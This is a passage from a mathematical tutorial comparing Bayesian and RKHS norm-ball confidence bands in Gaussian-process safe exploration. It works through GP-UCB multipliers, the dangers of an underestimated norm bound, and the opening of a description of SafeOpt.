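By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute error is at most ‖f‖ ‖r‖, and the unit-norm function r/‖r‖ attains this bound. The largest error over all functions of norm at most one is therefore ‖r‖. Because r is a finite kernel sum, its squared norm has a closed form, which matches the expression above term by term.

So for any weights, the root-mean-square error over prior samples equals the worst error over RKHS functions of norm one. The posterior mean's weights minimise both errors, and the minimum is σₙ(x). Kanagawa and colleagues prove the general version, which replaces the error at x with any continuous linear operation on f, such as an integral.

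This holds even though the samples aren't in the RKHS, because the error involves f at only n + 1 inputs. Both calculations use only the kernel's values at those inputs, so neither involves the infinite tail of the series.

The two calculations have only the number σₙ(x) in common. About 32% of prior samples have an error larger than σₙ(x), while no function of norm one does. Under the Bayesian reading, the band ±1.96σₙ(x) contains f(x) with probability 95%. If f is in a norm ball of radius B, the band ±Bσₙ(x) contains f(x) with certainty. This second guarantee is much older than safe exploration. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, trace the noise-free case to a 1959 paper by Weinberger and Golomb.

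### One measurement

As an example, we use the squared-exponential kernel with variance and lengthscale 1 to predict the function's value at x = 1 from a single measurement y at x = 0. The kernel value between the two inputs is 0.607, so the posterior mean is 0.607y. The posterior variance is 1 − 0.607² = 0.632, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.795.

The Bayesian 95% band at x = 1 is then ±1.56 around the posterior mean, and the norm ball with B = 2 gives ±1.59. The two bands would look almost identical on a plot, but the Bayesian band misses f(1) for one prior sample in twenty, while the norm-ball band contains f(1) for every function in the ball.

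The ball's band can be made narrower by taking the measured value into account. The difference f − μₙ is zero at all measured inputs, and μₙ is a weighted sum of bumps centred at those inputs, so the reproducing property makes the two orthogonal. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖f − μₙ‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖μₙ‖² ≤ B² − ‖μₙ‖²,

and the error at x is at most √(B² − ‖μₙ‖²) σₙ(x). One can think of B² as a budget, part of which f has already spent in order to pass through the data. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, describe this sharper bound as known but not widely disseminated. It is also the best possible, since for every value in the interval some function in the ball fits the data and takes that value at x.

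With one measurement at 0, ‖μₙ‖ is |y|, so measuring y = 1 reduces the multiplier from 2 to √3 and the half-width from 1.59 to 1.38. Other values of y have very different effects.

| y | Posterior mean at x = 1 | Bayesian 95% half-width | Half-width for the ball, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 1.27 | 1.56 | no function in the ball fits |

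The Bayesian half-width is the same in every row, but the ball's half-width shrinks to zero as y approaches 2. At y = 2, the only function in the ball that matches the measurement is 2k(·, 0).

The sharper band can be badly wrong if B is slightly too small. Suppose the engineer enters B = 2 but the true norm is 2.5, and the measurement is 1.95. The data are still compatible with B = 2, and the sharper band has a half-width of 0.35. The correct half-width, for B = 2.5, is 1.24, about three and a half times as large. The cruder band of ±1.59 would still have contained f(1). Although the sharper bound is the better theorem, an engineer who isn't sure of B therefore has a good reason not to use it.

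If B is right, the sharper bound lets the algorithm explore further. With y = 1, an algorithm that compares the lower edge of the band with the threshold h = 0 may go as far as x = 0.54 with the multiplier √3, compared with 0.47 with the multiplier 2 and 0.48 with the Bayesian multiplier 1.96.

Maddalena and colleagues also show that after a further measurement, the ball's interval at x always lies within the old one. The Bayesian interval can move outside its earlier limits. For example, after y = 1 it runs from −0.95 to 2.16 at x = 1, but a direct measurement there could still return 2.5, and the interval would then shrink to that one point.

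The ball's band keeps this form when the noise is bounded but nonzero. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026), the squared multiplier is the budget for f plus a budget for the noise, minus the part the data have used up.

### A function that is zero at every measurement

The function that reaches the ball's limit can be written down. With the weights of the posterior mean, r is zero at every measured input and equals σₙ(x)² at x, and its norm is σₙ(x). The function

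g = B r / σₙ(x)

therefore has norm B, is zero at all the data, and takes the value Bσₙ(x) at x. For the example above with B = 3, it is

g(z) = 3 [k(z, 1) − 0.607 k(z, 0)] / 0.795,

which is 0 at z = 0 and 2.39 at z = 1.

Suppose the safety function is −g and the threshold is h = −2. The measurement at x = 0 returns 0, which is above the threshold. The posterior mean is zero everywhere. The lower edge of the Bayesian 95% band at x = 1 is −1.56, so the algorithm declares x = 1 safe, but the true value there is −2.39. Under the prior, an error of at least three standard deviations at a given input has a probability of about 0.3%. The function −g is permitted like any other under the frequentist assumption with B = 3.

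A larger multiplier doesn't solve the problem, because for any fixed Bayesian multiplier β and any finite set of data, an RKHS ball of radius B > β contains a function that leaves the band. More measurements of zero don't reduce the ball's multiplier either, since fitting them requires no RKHS norm and leaves the full bound B available.

The construction also works when the algorithm chooses each input based on earlier measurements, provided that the algorithm is deterministic. First we run it on the zero function, where it tries n inputs and would next try an untested input x. Then we build −g from the n inputs and x. On −g the algorithm also measures n zeros, so it makes the same choices and tries x, where the value is −Bσₙ(x). If the threshold lies between −Bσₙ(x) and −βσₙ(x), the algorithm has tried an unsafe input that its rule allowed.

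Without noise, repeating the experiment with the same function and inputs always gives the same data, so the band's coverage for a fixed function is either 0 or 1. In the factory example, each of the 1,000 machines would either always fail or never fail. The frequentist guarantee then holds with certainty for every f in the ball, so δ is needed only in the Bayesian guarantee.

### What happens on a finite grid

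The bands so far apply to a single input, but a safety guarantee has to hold on all of D at once. For the ball, the same band works, because a statement that is certain at each input is certain at all of them. The Bayesian reading requires a larger multiplier.

Suppose D is a grid of N points. Let f be the column of the function's N values on D, and let K be the N × N kernel matrix. The smallest norm of any RKHS function with these values is √(fᵀK⁻¹f), which is finite even when the values come from a prior sample.

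Under the prior, fᵀK⁻¹f is a sum of N independent squared standard Gaussians, so it has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom, mean N and standard deviation √(2N). If B is chosen so that the ball contains exactly 95% of the prior samples, the ball's band can also be used as a Bayesian band. It holds with probability at least 95%, because it can fail only for samples outside the ball.

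The direct Bayesian argument adds up the failure probabilities of the N points. A standard Gaussian exceeds c in absolute value with probability at most exp(−c²/2), so the multiplier √(2 log(N/δ)) keeps the sum at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the two arguments give the following multipliers, before the ball's budget is reduced for the data.

| Grid points N | Bayesian multiplier | Radius of the ball with 95% of samples |
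|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 32.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 101.2 |

With 1,000 points, the ball's band is more than seven times as wide, for the same prior, the same data and the same probability.

The reason is that a function f in the ball can have its entire norm in the one component that determines the error at a test input x. Choose an orthonormal basis whose first element is r/‖r‖. The error at x is then σₙ(x) times the first coefficient of f. In a prior sample all N coefficients are standard Gaussians, so the first accounts on average for only 1/N of the squared norm. In a function from the ball it can account for all of it, as it does in g. Such functions are possible but extremely rare under the prior, whereas the ball does not weight functions by probability.

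Subtracting the part of the ball's squared radius that the measurements use up narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For a typical sample on 100 points, 50 measurements use up about 50 of the squared radius of 124.3, which leaves a multiplier of 8.6. After 90 measurements, the multiplier is still about 5.9.

The ball's band holds in every round of the search, because whether f lies in the ball does not depend on the data. The Bayesian multiplier in the table covers only one round. Extending it to 100 rounds on 100 points by the same argument raises it from 3.9 to 4.9, which is still less than half of 11.2.

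Refining the grid affects the two multipliers differently. Each new point adds a degree of freedom, so the radius that holds 95% of the samples grows like √N, without limit. The Bayesian multiplier grows only like √(log N), and part of this growth is an artefact of adding up probabilities as if neighbouring points could fail separately. For a squared-exponential prior on an interval ten lengthscales long, before any measurement, a multiplier of 2.91 is enough for any grid, however fine. This follows from bounding the expected number of times a sample crosses a given level.

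A norm bound isn't always wasteful. If f is a fixed RKHS function with norm at most 2, its norm on any grid is also at most 2, because restricting a function to fewer inputs can't increase the norm needed to match it. The ball's multiplier then stays at 2 for every N, well below the Bayesian 3.9 or 4.5. The multiplier grows like √N when the ball has to contain prior samples, and an engineer who derives B from knowledge about f avoids that growth.

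### Refuting a norm ball with data

The squared norm of the posterior mean, Sₙ = ‖μₙ‖², also gives a way of testing the assumptions. Maddalena and colleagues prove their bound by asking how Sₙ changes when one more measurement comes in. It grows by the squared prediction error at the new input, divided by the posterior variance there. Starting from no data, this gives

Sₙ = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μᵢ₋₁(xᵢ))² / σᵢ₋₁(xᵢ)²,

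where μᵢ₋₁ and σᵢ₋₁ come from the first i − 1 measurements. Each term is the square of a surprise, counted in posterior standard deviations. A measurement that agrees exactly with the prediction adds nothing.

For a prior sample, the surprises are independent standard Gaussians, so Sₙ is chi-squared with n degrees of freedom and has mean n. For a function in the RKHS, Sₙ cannot exceed ‖f‖², because μₙ has the smallest norm of all functions that fit the data. If B = 2, the squared surprises add up to at most 4 over the entire search, however long it is. The function can differ from its prediction by one standard deviation four times, or by two standard deviations once, and after that every prediction must be exactly right.

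Once Sₙ exceeds B², no function in the ball can fit the data, so f must lie outside it. If f is a prior sample, Sₙ exceeds B² with a probability of about 95% after 10 measurements for B = 2, and after 125 measurements for B = 10.

These numbers rely on exact measurements, an assumption that matters most for smooth kernels. With ten well-placed measurements on the interval from −1 to 1, the posterior standard deviation of the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 is below 0.00002 everywhere. The next measurement would differ from its predicted value by about that much, which is too small for a real sensor to detect. The differences are larger for rougher kernels and for inputs spread over many lengthscales.

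No finite set of exact measurements can confirm that f lies in a given ball. Adding a multiple of r to f changes none of the measured values, and a large enough multiple makes the norm as large as one likes. With the single measurement y = 1, the smallest-norm function that fits has norm 1, but a function of norm 1,000 also fits. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, note that if f lies outside the RKHS, the norm of μₙ tends to infinity as the inputs become dense. But the norm is finite at every finite n, so some ball is consistent with the measurements.

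√Sₙ is therefore a poor choice for B, because it is a lower bound on ‖f‖ and usually too small. In the sharper bound, it also makes the multiplier √(B² − Sₙ) zero, so the engineer would claim to know f exactly everywhere after any number of measurements.

Measurements can't refute the prior in the same strict sense, because every set of values on a finite grid is possible under it. But a very high or very low Sₙ can make the prior implausible. After 100 measurements, Sₙ lies between 74 and 130 for 95% of prior samples. A value of 300 would suggest that f is larger or rougher than the prior implies. A value of 4, as for an RKHS function of norm 2, would suggest that f is much smaller or smoother.

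In safe exploration, the observation that shows B was too small usually comes too late to prevent the first mistake, and it may be the unsafe trial itself. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* stresses that earlier methods offer no formal safety guarantee if their assumption about the safety function is wrong. An engineer who monitors Sₙ can at least find out that the assumption was wrong.

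### Fitting the scale of the kernel

In practice, engineers often fit the kernel to the data. The simplest case is a single scale: replace k by s²k and choose the s that makes the measured values most likely under the prior. The posterior mean stays the same and the posterior standard deviation becomes sσₙ(x). Karvonen and colleagues build their analysis on the fact that the fitted value is

ŝ = ‖μₙ‖ / √n,

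so that ŝ² is Sₙ/n, the average squared surprise.

If f is a prior sample from k, the squared surprises average 1 and ŝ tends to 1. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) proves this with probability one for the Brownian-motion kernel and equally spaced inputs. If the true scale differs from 1, ŝ tends to the true scale instead. If f is in the RKHS, Sₙ is bounded and ŝ is at most ‖f‖/√n, so the fitted scale goes to zero however large the norm is.

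One example is f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1. With the Brownian-motion kernel min(x, x′), μₙ connects the data points with straight lines, and Sₙ is the sum of the squared increments of f, each divided by the distance between its inputs. For n equally spaced inputs up to 1, Sₙ = 4/3 − 1/(3n²), which approaches the squared norm of f, the integral of (2x)², as n grows. After 100 measurements, ŝ is 0.115. For a Brownian sample with the same number of measurements, each squared increment equals the distance between its inputs on average, so Sₙ averages 100 and ŝ is close to 1.

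Even the reduced scale is too large for this f. Midway between two neighbouring inputs, the error is 0.000025 and the fitted standard deviation is 0.0058, more than 200 times as much. Naslidnyk and colleagues compare this method with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each value from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. They prove that cross-validation can adapt to a wider range of smoothness than maximum likelihood can. For this f, cross-validation gives a scale of about 0.020, and the standard deviation is still about 40 times the error.

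When f is rougher than the prior samples, the fitted scale grows instead. In one example, Naslidnyk and colleagues fit the Brownian-motion kernel to two samples by maximum likelihood. The squared scale is 3.73 for fractional Brownian motion with Hurst index 0.2, which is rougher than Brownian motion, and 0.067 for integrated Brownian motion, which is smoother. Fitting the scale therefore adjusts the band's width in the right direction, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

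It is less clear whether the correction is large enough. Karvonen and colleagues show that for a function in the RKHS, the ratio of the error to the fitted standard deviation grows at most like √n. They call this slow overconfidence "at worst", and their experiments suggest that the true behaviour is better. But the theorem doesn't exclude a band that is too narrow by a factor of √n, which would be useless for safety. For example, a function of norm 2 might be measured 100 times. If Sₙ is 3.9, the fitted 95% band has a multiplier of 0.39 and the remaining budget allows an error of at most 0.32, both in units of the original σₙ, so the band holds. If Sₙ is only 3, the multiplier is 0.34 but the remaining budget allows an error of 1, so the band could fail. We can't tell from the measured values whether the band holds, because the remaining budget depends on ‖f‖.

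Multiplying the fitted band by √n would remove this overconfidence in the limit, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that doing so has a statistical justification. The widened band uses √Sₙ, the lower bound on ‖f‖, as if it were B.

Fitting the scale also changes what a norm bound means. The norm of a function under s²k is its norm under k divided by s, so a ball of radius B under k is the same set of functions as a ball of radius B/s under s²k, and it gives the same band. An engineer who refits the scale but leaves B at 2 assumes a different ball each time. Under the fitted kernel, the squared norm of μₙ is Sₙ/ŝ², which equals n for any function. With B = 2, μₙ is outside the ball from the fifth measurement on, and the data then contradict the norm bound used to derive the band.

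## GP-UCB: two theorems for one algorithm

With exact measurements, the Gaussian-process prior and the norm bound give the same band apart from the multiplier. With noisy measurements, the errors in earlier readings influence where the algorithm measures next, because it uses those readings to choose each new input. This is harmless for a prior sample, but for a fixed function it makes the proof harder and can widen the band. Srinivas and colleagues analysed both cases for GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound).

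GP-UCB maximises a reward f and has no safety threshold h, so nothing in it keeps the trials safe. In round t it tries the input where the upper edge of the confidence band, μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x), is highest. The upper edge can be high because the estimate is high or because the uncertainty is large, so the algorithm both uses what is known and explores what isn't. Later methods for safe exploration adopted its confidence bands.

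Regret measures how well GP-UCB does. If x* is the best input, the regret of round t is f(x*) − f(xₜ), and the goal is for the average regret over T rounds to go to zero as T grows. Suppose the band contains f in round t. Then f(x*) is at most the upper edge at x*, which is at most the upper edge at xₜ, and f(xₜ) is at least the lower edge at xₜ. The regret of the round is therefore at most the width of the band at xₜ, which is 2βₜσₜ₋₁(xₜ). This step is the same whether f is a prior sample or a fixed function.

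To add up these widths, Srinivas and colleagues use the information gain of the trials,

½ log det(I + Kₜ/λ) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + σᵢ₋₁(xᵢ)²/λ),

with natural logarithms. It measures how much the readings reduce the uncertainty about f under the prior. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, a first trial contributes 2.31, and a second trial at the same input only 0.34. The maximum information gain γₜ is the largest value that any t inputs could give, so it depends on the kernel, the domain and λ but not on the readings. The total regret after T rounds is then at most √(C T γ_T) β_T, where C = 8/log(1 + 1/λ). All that remains is to find multipliers for which the band holds, and here the two assumptions need separate proofs.

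### The band for a prior sample

Let f be a prior sample, let the noise be Gaussian with variance λ, and let D be finite with |D| inputs. Given the readings before round t, f(x) is Gaussian with mean μₜ₋₁(x) and standard deviation σₜ₋₁(x). For a multiplier c, the tail bound used on the noise-free grid therefore limits the probability of failure at each input to exp(−c²/2). Summing over the inputs limits the probability of a failure anywhere in D in this round to |D| exp(−c²/2).

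The rounds must share the total failure probability δ. Srinivas and colleagues give round t the share 6δ/(π²t²), which works because the sum of 1/t² over all rounds is π²/6. Solving for c gives

βₜ = √(2 log(|D| t² π² / (6δ))).

With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the failure probability allotted to round 50 is about 12 in a million, or 12 in a billion for each input. The multiplier is 4.6 in round 1, 6.0 in round 50 and 7.0 in round 1,000. With a million inputs, the multiplier in round 50 rises only to 7.1.

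A continuous domain has infinitely many inputs, so the proof can't add up probabilities over all of them. It instead uses a bound on the slopes of prior samples. For suitable constants a and b, the probability that any given partial derivative exceeds L somewhere in the domain must be at most a exp(−(L/b)²). Then, with high probability, f is not too steep, and the proof can choose a grid for round t so fine that f changes by at most 1/t² between any input and the nearest grid point. The grid needs more points as t grows, but the bound depends on their number only through a logarithm.

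For the squared-exponential kernel on an interval ten lengthscales long, a = 6.5 and b = √2 are valid constants. The grid for round 50 then has about 88,000 points, and the theorem's multiplier is 6.9.

The slope condition fails for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, whose samples are nowhere differentiable, and Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that no theorem of this form holds for that kernel. They verify the condition for kernels that are four times differentiable, including Matérn kernels with ν > 2. This excludes ν = 3/2, but the condition holds in that case too because the samples have continuous first derivatives.

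### When earlier readings decide the next input

The proof for prior samples conditions on the readings and then treats the inputs as known. This avoids the bias that can arise when an algorithm uses earlier readings to decide where to measure. For example, suppose a fixed function has f(x) = 0 at some input x, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An algorithm measures at x. If the reading is +1, it measures there once more, and if the reading is −1, it goes elsewhere and never returns. The average of the readings at x is then −1 in half of all runs, 0 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. Its mean is −0.25, although each reading has mean zero. This happens because the algorithm takes a second reading, which tends to correct the first, only when the first is too high.

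This doesn't invalidate the Bayesian calculation. Given f, the probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of the readings and the probabilities of the algorithm's choices. Each choice depends on earlier readings (and perhaps on a coin toss) but not directly on f, so the choice probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule. The posterior is the same as if someone had fixed the inputs in advance. The bias remains for the function with f(x) = 0, but the Bayesian guarantee only concerns the average over the prior.

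For safety, the conditioning argument gives more than the theorem uses. Once the readings are known, the next input xₜ is known too, and f(xₜ) is Gaussian like any other value. If only the inputs actually tried have to be safe, there is no need to add up probabilities over D, and the multiplier drops to

√(2 log(t² π² / (6δ))),

which is 4.8 in round 50. Srinivas and colleagues prove this as a step towards their continuous theorem. It requires no bound on slopes, so it also works for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel. Regret needs the larger multiplier because it involves f(x*), and x* depends on f itself rather than on the readings. An engineer who wants to certify a whole region of settings also needs the larger one.

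A fixed function allows no such saving, because the choice of xₜ can favour inputs where the noise has pushed the estimate up. If all inputs are fixed in advance, the noise part of the error at x is a sum of independent errors with known weights. *Open Problem* (Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi, 2021) gives the resulting multiplier for a single input as B + √(2 log(2/δ)) when λ matches the noise variance, or 3.7 with B = 1 and δ = 0.05. When the inputs depend on the readings, the weights depend on the noise they multiply, so this calculation is no longer valid.

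### The band for a fixed function

Srinivas and colleagues get around the dependence by following one number through the search. For a function g in the RKHS, define a new norm after t trials by

‖g‖ₜ² = ‖g‖² + (1/λ) Σᵢ g(xᵢ)².

The posterior covariance is the reproducing kernel for this norm, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|μₜ(x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖μₜ − f‖ₜ σₜ(x)

for every x in D. A bound on ‖μₜ − f‖ₜ is therefore a valid multiplier for all inputs at once, whether there are a thousand of them or infinitely many. Before any trial μ₀ is zero, and the number is just ‖f‖.

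Each trial can increase the square of this number through two terms. One is proportional to the noise times the error of the previous prediction at xₜ. The other is proportional to the squared noise, and the sum of these squared-noise terms over the whole search is at most about 2.9γₜ.

The terms with the prediction error are the difficult ones. The prediction at xₜ is fixed before the noise of round t is drawn, so each of these terms has mean zero given the past, however the algorithm chose xₜ. Their running total is therefore a martingale, and Freedman's inequality bounds how far it can move from zero, given limits on its steps and their variances. The steps are small only if earlier predictions were good, so the proof goes round by round. If the band has held so far, the steps are small, and the band very probably holds in the next round too.

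The theorem assumes that ‖f‖ ≤ B and that the noise never exceeds √λ in absolute value. The multiplier is

βₜ = √(2B² + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)).

(Srinivas and colleagues write B for the bound on the squared norm and βₜ for the square of the multiplier.)

### From a thousand standard deviations to six

At round 50, with δ = 0.05, B = 1 and γ = 10, the frequentist multiplier is 994, compared with 6.0 for a prior sample on 1,000 inputs. This value of γ is a realistic information gain for a squared-exponential kernel on an interval one to two lengthscales long, with λ = 0.01. The norm bound contributes almost nothing to the frequentist multiplier, since 2B² is 2 and the other term is nearly a million.

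A band this wide is useless for safety. If all 49 trials before round 50 took place at one input, the posterior standard deviation there is 0.0143 and the band is ±14.2. A function of norm at most 1 lies between −1 and 1 everywhere when k(x, x) = 1, so the norm bound alone gives a narrower band before the first trial.

The large constant matters less for regret, because the theorem bounds how fast total regret grows with T, and a factor of 300 doesn't change that rate. Still, *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the bound "quite loose".

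Later work replaced the round-by-round argument with a shorter one. Take λ = 1 and noise that is sub-Gaussian with level R = 1. For any fixed function g, the quantity

exp(Σᵢ εᵢ g(xᵢ) − ½ Σᵢ g(xᵢ)²)

starts at 1, and its expected value never rises from one round to the next. The same is true of its average over many functions g. If one averages over functions drawn from the Gaussian-process prior, the result has a closed form, in which the noise part of the error appears in the exponent and √det(I + Kₜ) in the denominator. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, it stays below 20 for the entire search with probability at least 95%, and taking logarithms turns this into a bound on the noise part. So prior samples appear even in the frequentist proof, but only as a device for calculation, while f stays fixed.

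Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, used an argument of this type to obtain the multiplier B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ))). It removes the factor of 300 and the power of the logarithm, and it allows any sub-Gaussian noise. A slightly better result was already available in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021), in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*, state it as

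βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(2(γₜ₋₁ + log(1/δ))).

In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) were surprised that central papers in the field had not cited the thesis. They give a simpler proof that starts in finitely many dimensions and then takes the limit.

One can also replace the maximum information gain with the gain of the inputs actually tried. Fiedler and colleagues recommend the thesis result in this form for safe exploration, because γₜ is hard to compute and makes the band wider than necessary. With t measurements in hand, the multiplier is

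B + (R/√λ) √(2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + Kₜ/λ)).

If all 49 trials are at one input, every entry of the kernel matrix is 1 and the determinant is 1 + 49/λ. For λ = R² = 0.01, its logarithm is 8.50. Since 2 log 20 is 5.99, the multiplier is 1 + √14.49 = 4.8, and the band at that input shrinks from ±14.2 to ±0.069. This reduction is useful in safe exploration, where the first trials are all close together.

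| Multiplier for round 50, δ = 0.05 | Assumption about f | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, 1,000 inputs | prior sample | 6.0 |
| Srinivas and colleagues, γ = 10 | norm at most 1 | 994 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, γ = 10, R = 1 | norm at most 1 | 6.3 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, γ = 10, λ = R² | norm at most 1 | 6.1 |
| Determinant form, 49 trials at one input, λ = R² = 0.01 | norm at most 1 | 4.8 |

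The values near 6 are close only because of the numbers chosen. Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier would be 15.4 with γ = 100, or 15.1 with B = 10 and γ = 10, while the multiplier for a prior sample contains neither B nor γ.

One also cannot compare multipliers computed with different values of λ, because λ changes σₜ as well as the multiplier. Chowdhury and Gopalan set λ to 1 + 2/T, just above 1, whatever the noise level. This is legitimate in the frequentist reading, where λ is only a penalty in the regression. The following values are for 49 trials at one input, with noise level R = 0.1 and B = 1.

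| λ | Multiplier (determinant form) | Posterior standard deviation | Half-width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14.0 | 0.0045 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 0.0143 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.141 | 0.186 |

The smallest multiplier belongs to the widest band.

### Can the information gain be removed?

When the inputs are fixed in advance, the multiplier for a fixed function doesn't contain the information gain. Vakili and colleagues asked whether adaptive trials could also do without it, and expected that a term growing only logarithmically with the number of trials would be enough.

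The answer matters most for rough functions of many parameters. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and six parameters, γₜ grows roughly as t^(6/11) on a continuous domain, so its square root grows by a factor of about 3.5 between round 50 and round 5,000. Over the same rounds, the multiplier for a prior sample on 1,000 inputs rises from 6.0 to 7.4.

In *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, Lattimore proved that choosing inputs adaptively can increase the error, in an idealised model where measurement is continuous in time. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) have now proved the same for separate trials in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*. Their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in one parameter and a periodic Sobolev kernel in another. The periodic parameter follows a fixed schedule, while the linear one is set using the noise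 in all earlier readings so that the errors build up at one input chosen beforehand. With probability at least 6/11, the error there is of order B + √γ, measured in posterior standard deviations when λ matches the noise variance. For this kernel, any multiplier that holds for every way of choosing inputs can be smaller than the existing one by at most a constant factor.

The design that achieves this is artificial because it uses the true f to recover the noise from the readings, which no real search could do. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel on its own has the same problem, and their result doesn't exclude a smaller multiplier for one particular algorithm. But an engineer who uses a smaller multiplier today would have no proof for it.

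The information gain also increases the regret bound. With Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier, the bound for GP-UCB grows like γ_T√T. For the six-parameter Matérn kernel, this is slightly faster than T, so the bound is uninformative. Whitehouse and colleagues let λ grow with the planned number of rounds, which gives a bound that grows like T^0.85.

### How agnostic is the theorem for a fixed function?

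Srinivas and colleagues prove Theorem 2 for prior samples on a continuous domain and Theorem 3 for RKHS functions, and conclude that "Neither Theorem 2 nor 3 encompasses the other." Prior samples have infinite RKHS norm, so Theorem 3 does not cover them. Theorem 3 also requires bounded noise, which rules out Gaussian noise, so neither theorem covers a fixed RKHS function measured with Gaussian noise. Later sub-Gaussian results closed that gap.

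On a finite set of inputs, a large enough norm ball contains most prior samples, but relying on it makes the multiplier larger than necessary when the measurements are noisy. For 1,000 inputs, the ball needs a radius of 32.8. With that radius and γ = 10, Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier is about 38, and the total failure probability is at most 10%. The direct Bayesian argument gives a multiplier of 6.0 for a failure probability of 5%.

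For the same reason, experiments on a finite set of inputs can hardly distinguish the two assumptions. Chowdhury and Gopalan compared algorithms over 30,000 rounds on 25 functions built to lie in the RKHS and on 25 prior samples. The algorithms ranked similarly on both, but the experiment used a set of 100 inputs, so the prior samples also had finite RKHS norm.

Srinivas and colleagues call the RKHS case "agnostic", which is harder to accept. In learning theory, an agnostic result usually doesn't assume that the true function belongs to the model class, but this theorem requires f to lie in the RKHS of the kernel that the algorithm uses. The theorem does avoid assuming a probability distribution over functions, and the noise need not be Gaussian or even identically distributed.

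This restriction can exclude plausible functions. Suppose f is a triangle wave, with a sharp corner where an actuator reaches its limit. It lies in the RKHS of the periodic Sobolev kernel of order 1, but not of order 2, because its second derivative is not square-integrable. An engineer who picks order 2 therefore gets no guarantee from the theorem, however large B is.

Cai and colleagues more exactly call the posterior in the RKHS setting "fictitious", because one uses the formulas without believing the prior. They also study an algorithm that permanently discards inputs whose upper confidence bound is too low, and warn that a kernel mismatch in the early rounds could make it discard the best input or even the entire domain. A mismatch may harm GP-UCB less, since it can always return to an input. A search with unsafe trials is closer to the discarding algorithm, because later data can't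 undo a crash.

### Guessing the norm bound

The theorem for a fixed function requires a bound B on the function's norm. Srinivas and colleagues remark that if no bound is known, "standard guess-and-doubling approaches suffice". These approaches start with a guess, say B = 1, and double it from time to time. If the true norm is 10, the guesses 1, 2, 4 and 8 are too small, but the band is valid from 16 onwards. Only finitely many rounds use a guess that is too small, so their contribution to the average regret goes to zero.

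This reasoning fails for safety, because the algorithm may try an unsafe input before B is doubled. Suppose the kernel is squared-exponential with lengthscale 1, the threshold is h = 0, and a nearly exact measurement at x = 0 returns 1. At x = 0.5 the posterior mean is 0.88 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.47. With the guess B = 1, the lower edge of the band is 0.41, so a safe-exploration algorithm may try x = 0.5. If the true norm is 4, the value there can be as low as −0.94. With B = 2, the lower edge would have been −0.06 and the algorithm would not have tried this input.

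The same mistake has a trivial effect on regret. A function of norm 4 never exceeds 4, so the trial adds at most 4.94 to total regret, which is less than 0.005 per round over 1,000 rounds. But if the function measures safety, the same trial may have destroyed the vehicle in the first flight. Starting with a very large guess for B and lowering it later doesn't solve this either, since no finite set of measurements can confirm that a smaller B is correct.

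The same asymmetry applies to tuning the multiplier by experiment. In simulations with prior samples, Srinivas and colleagues improved GP-UCB's performance by dividing the square of the multiplier by 5. With 1,000 inputs, this would lower the multiplier in round 50 from 6.0 to 2.7. An optimiser that is occasionally overconfident loses a little reward, and it often gains more by exploring less. But if a safe-exploration algorithm used 2.7 throughout and made 50 trials, each at an input where the lower edge just touched the threshold, the expected number of unsafe trials would be 0.17, even if the prior were exactly right.

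## SafeOpt: what a bounded RKHS norm assumes about the safety function

GP-UCB chooses inputs for reward alone. SafeOpt uses the same kind of confidence band, but it tries an input only if the band shows that f is at or above the threshold h there. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) for applications such as spinal cord therapy, where a badly chosen pattern of electrical stimulation can be painful. Their safety theorem assumes that the RKHS norm of f is at most B. This bound limits how large f can get and how fast it can change, and the kernel determines whether f can have a corner.

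### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt needs a finite set D of inputs, a kernel, the initial safe set S₀, the threshold h and a Lipschitz constant L such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L d(x, x′) for a chosen distance d. In the original version, f is both the reward and the safety function. Each round has four steps.

1. For every input, SafeOpt computes the band μₜ₋₁(x) ± βₜσₜ₋₁(x) and intersects it with the bands from earlier rounds. The lower edge lₜ(x) therefore never falls, and the upper edge uₜ(x) never rises.
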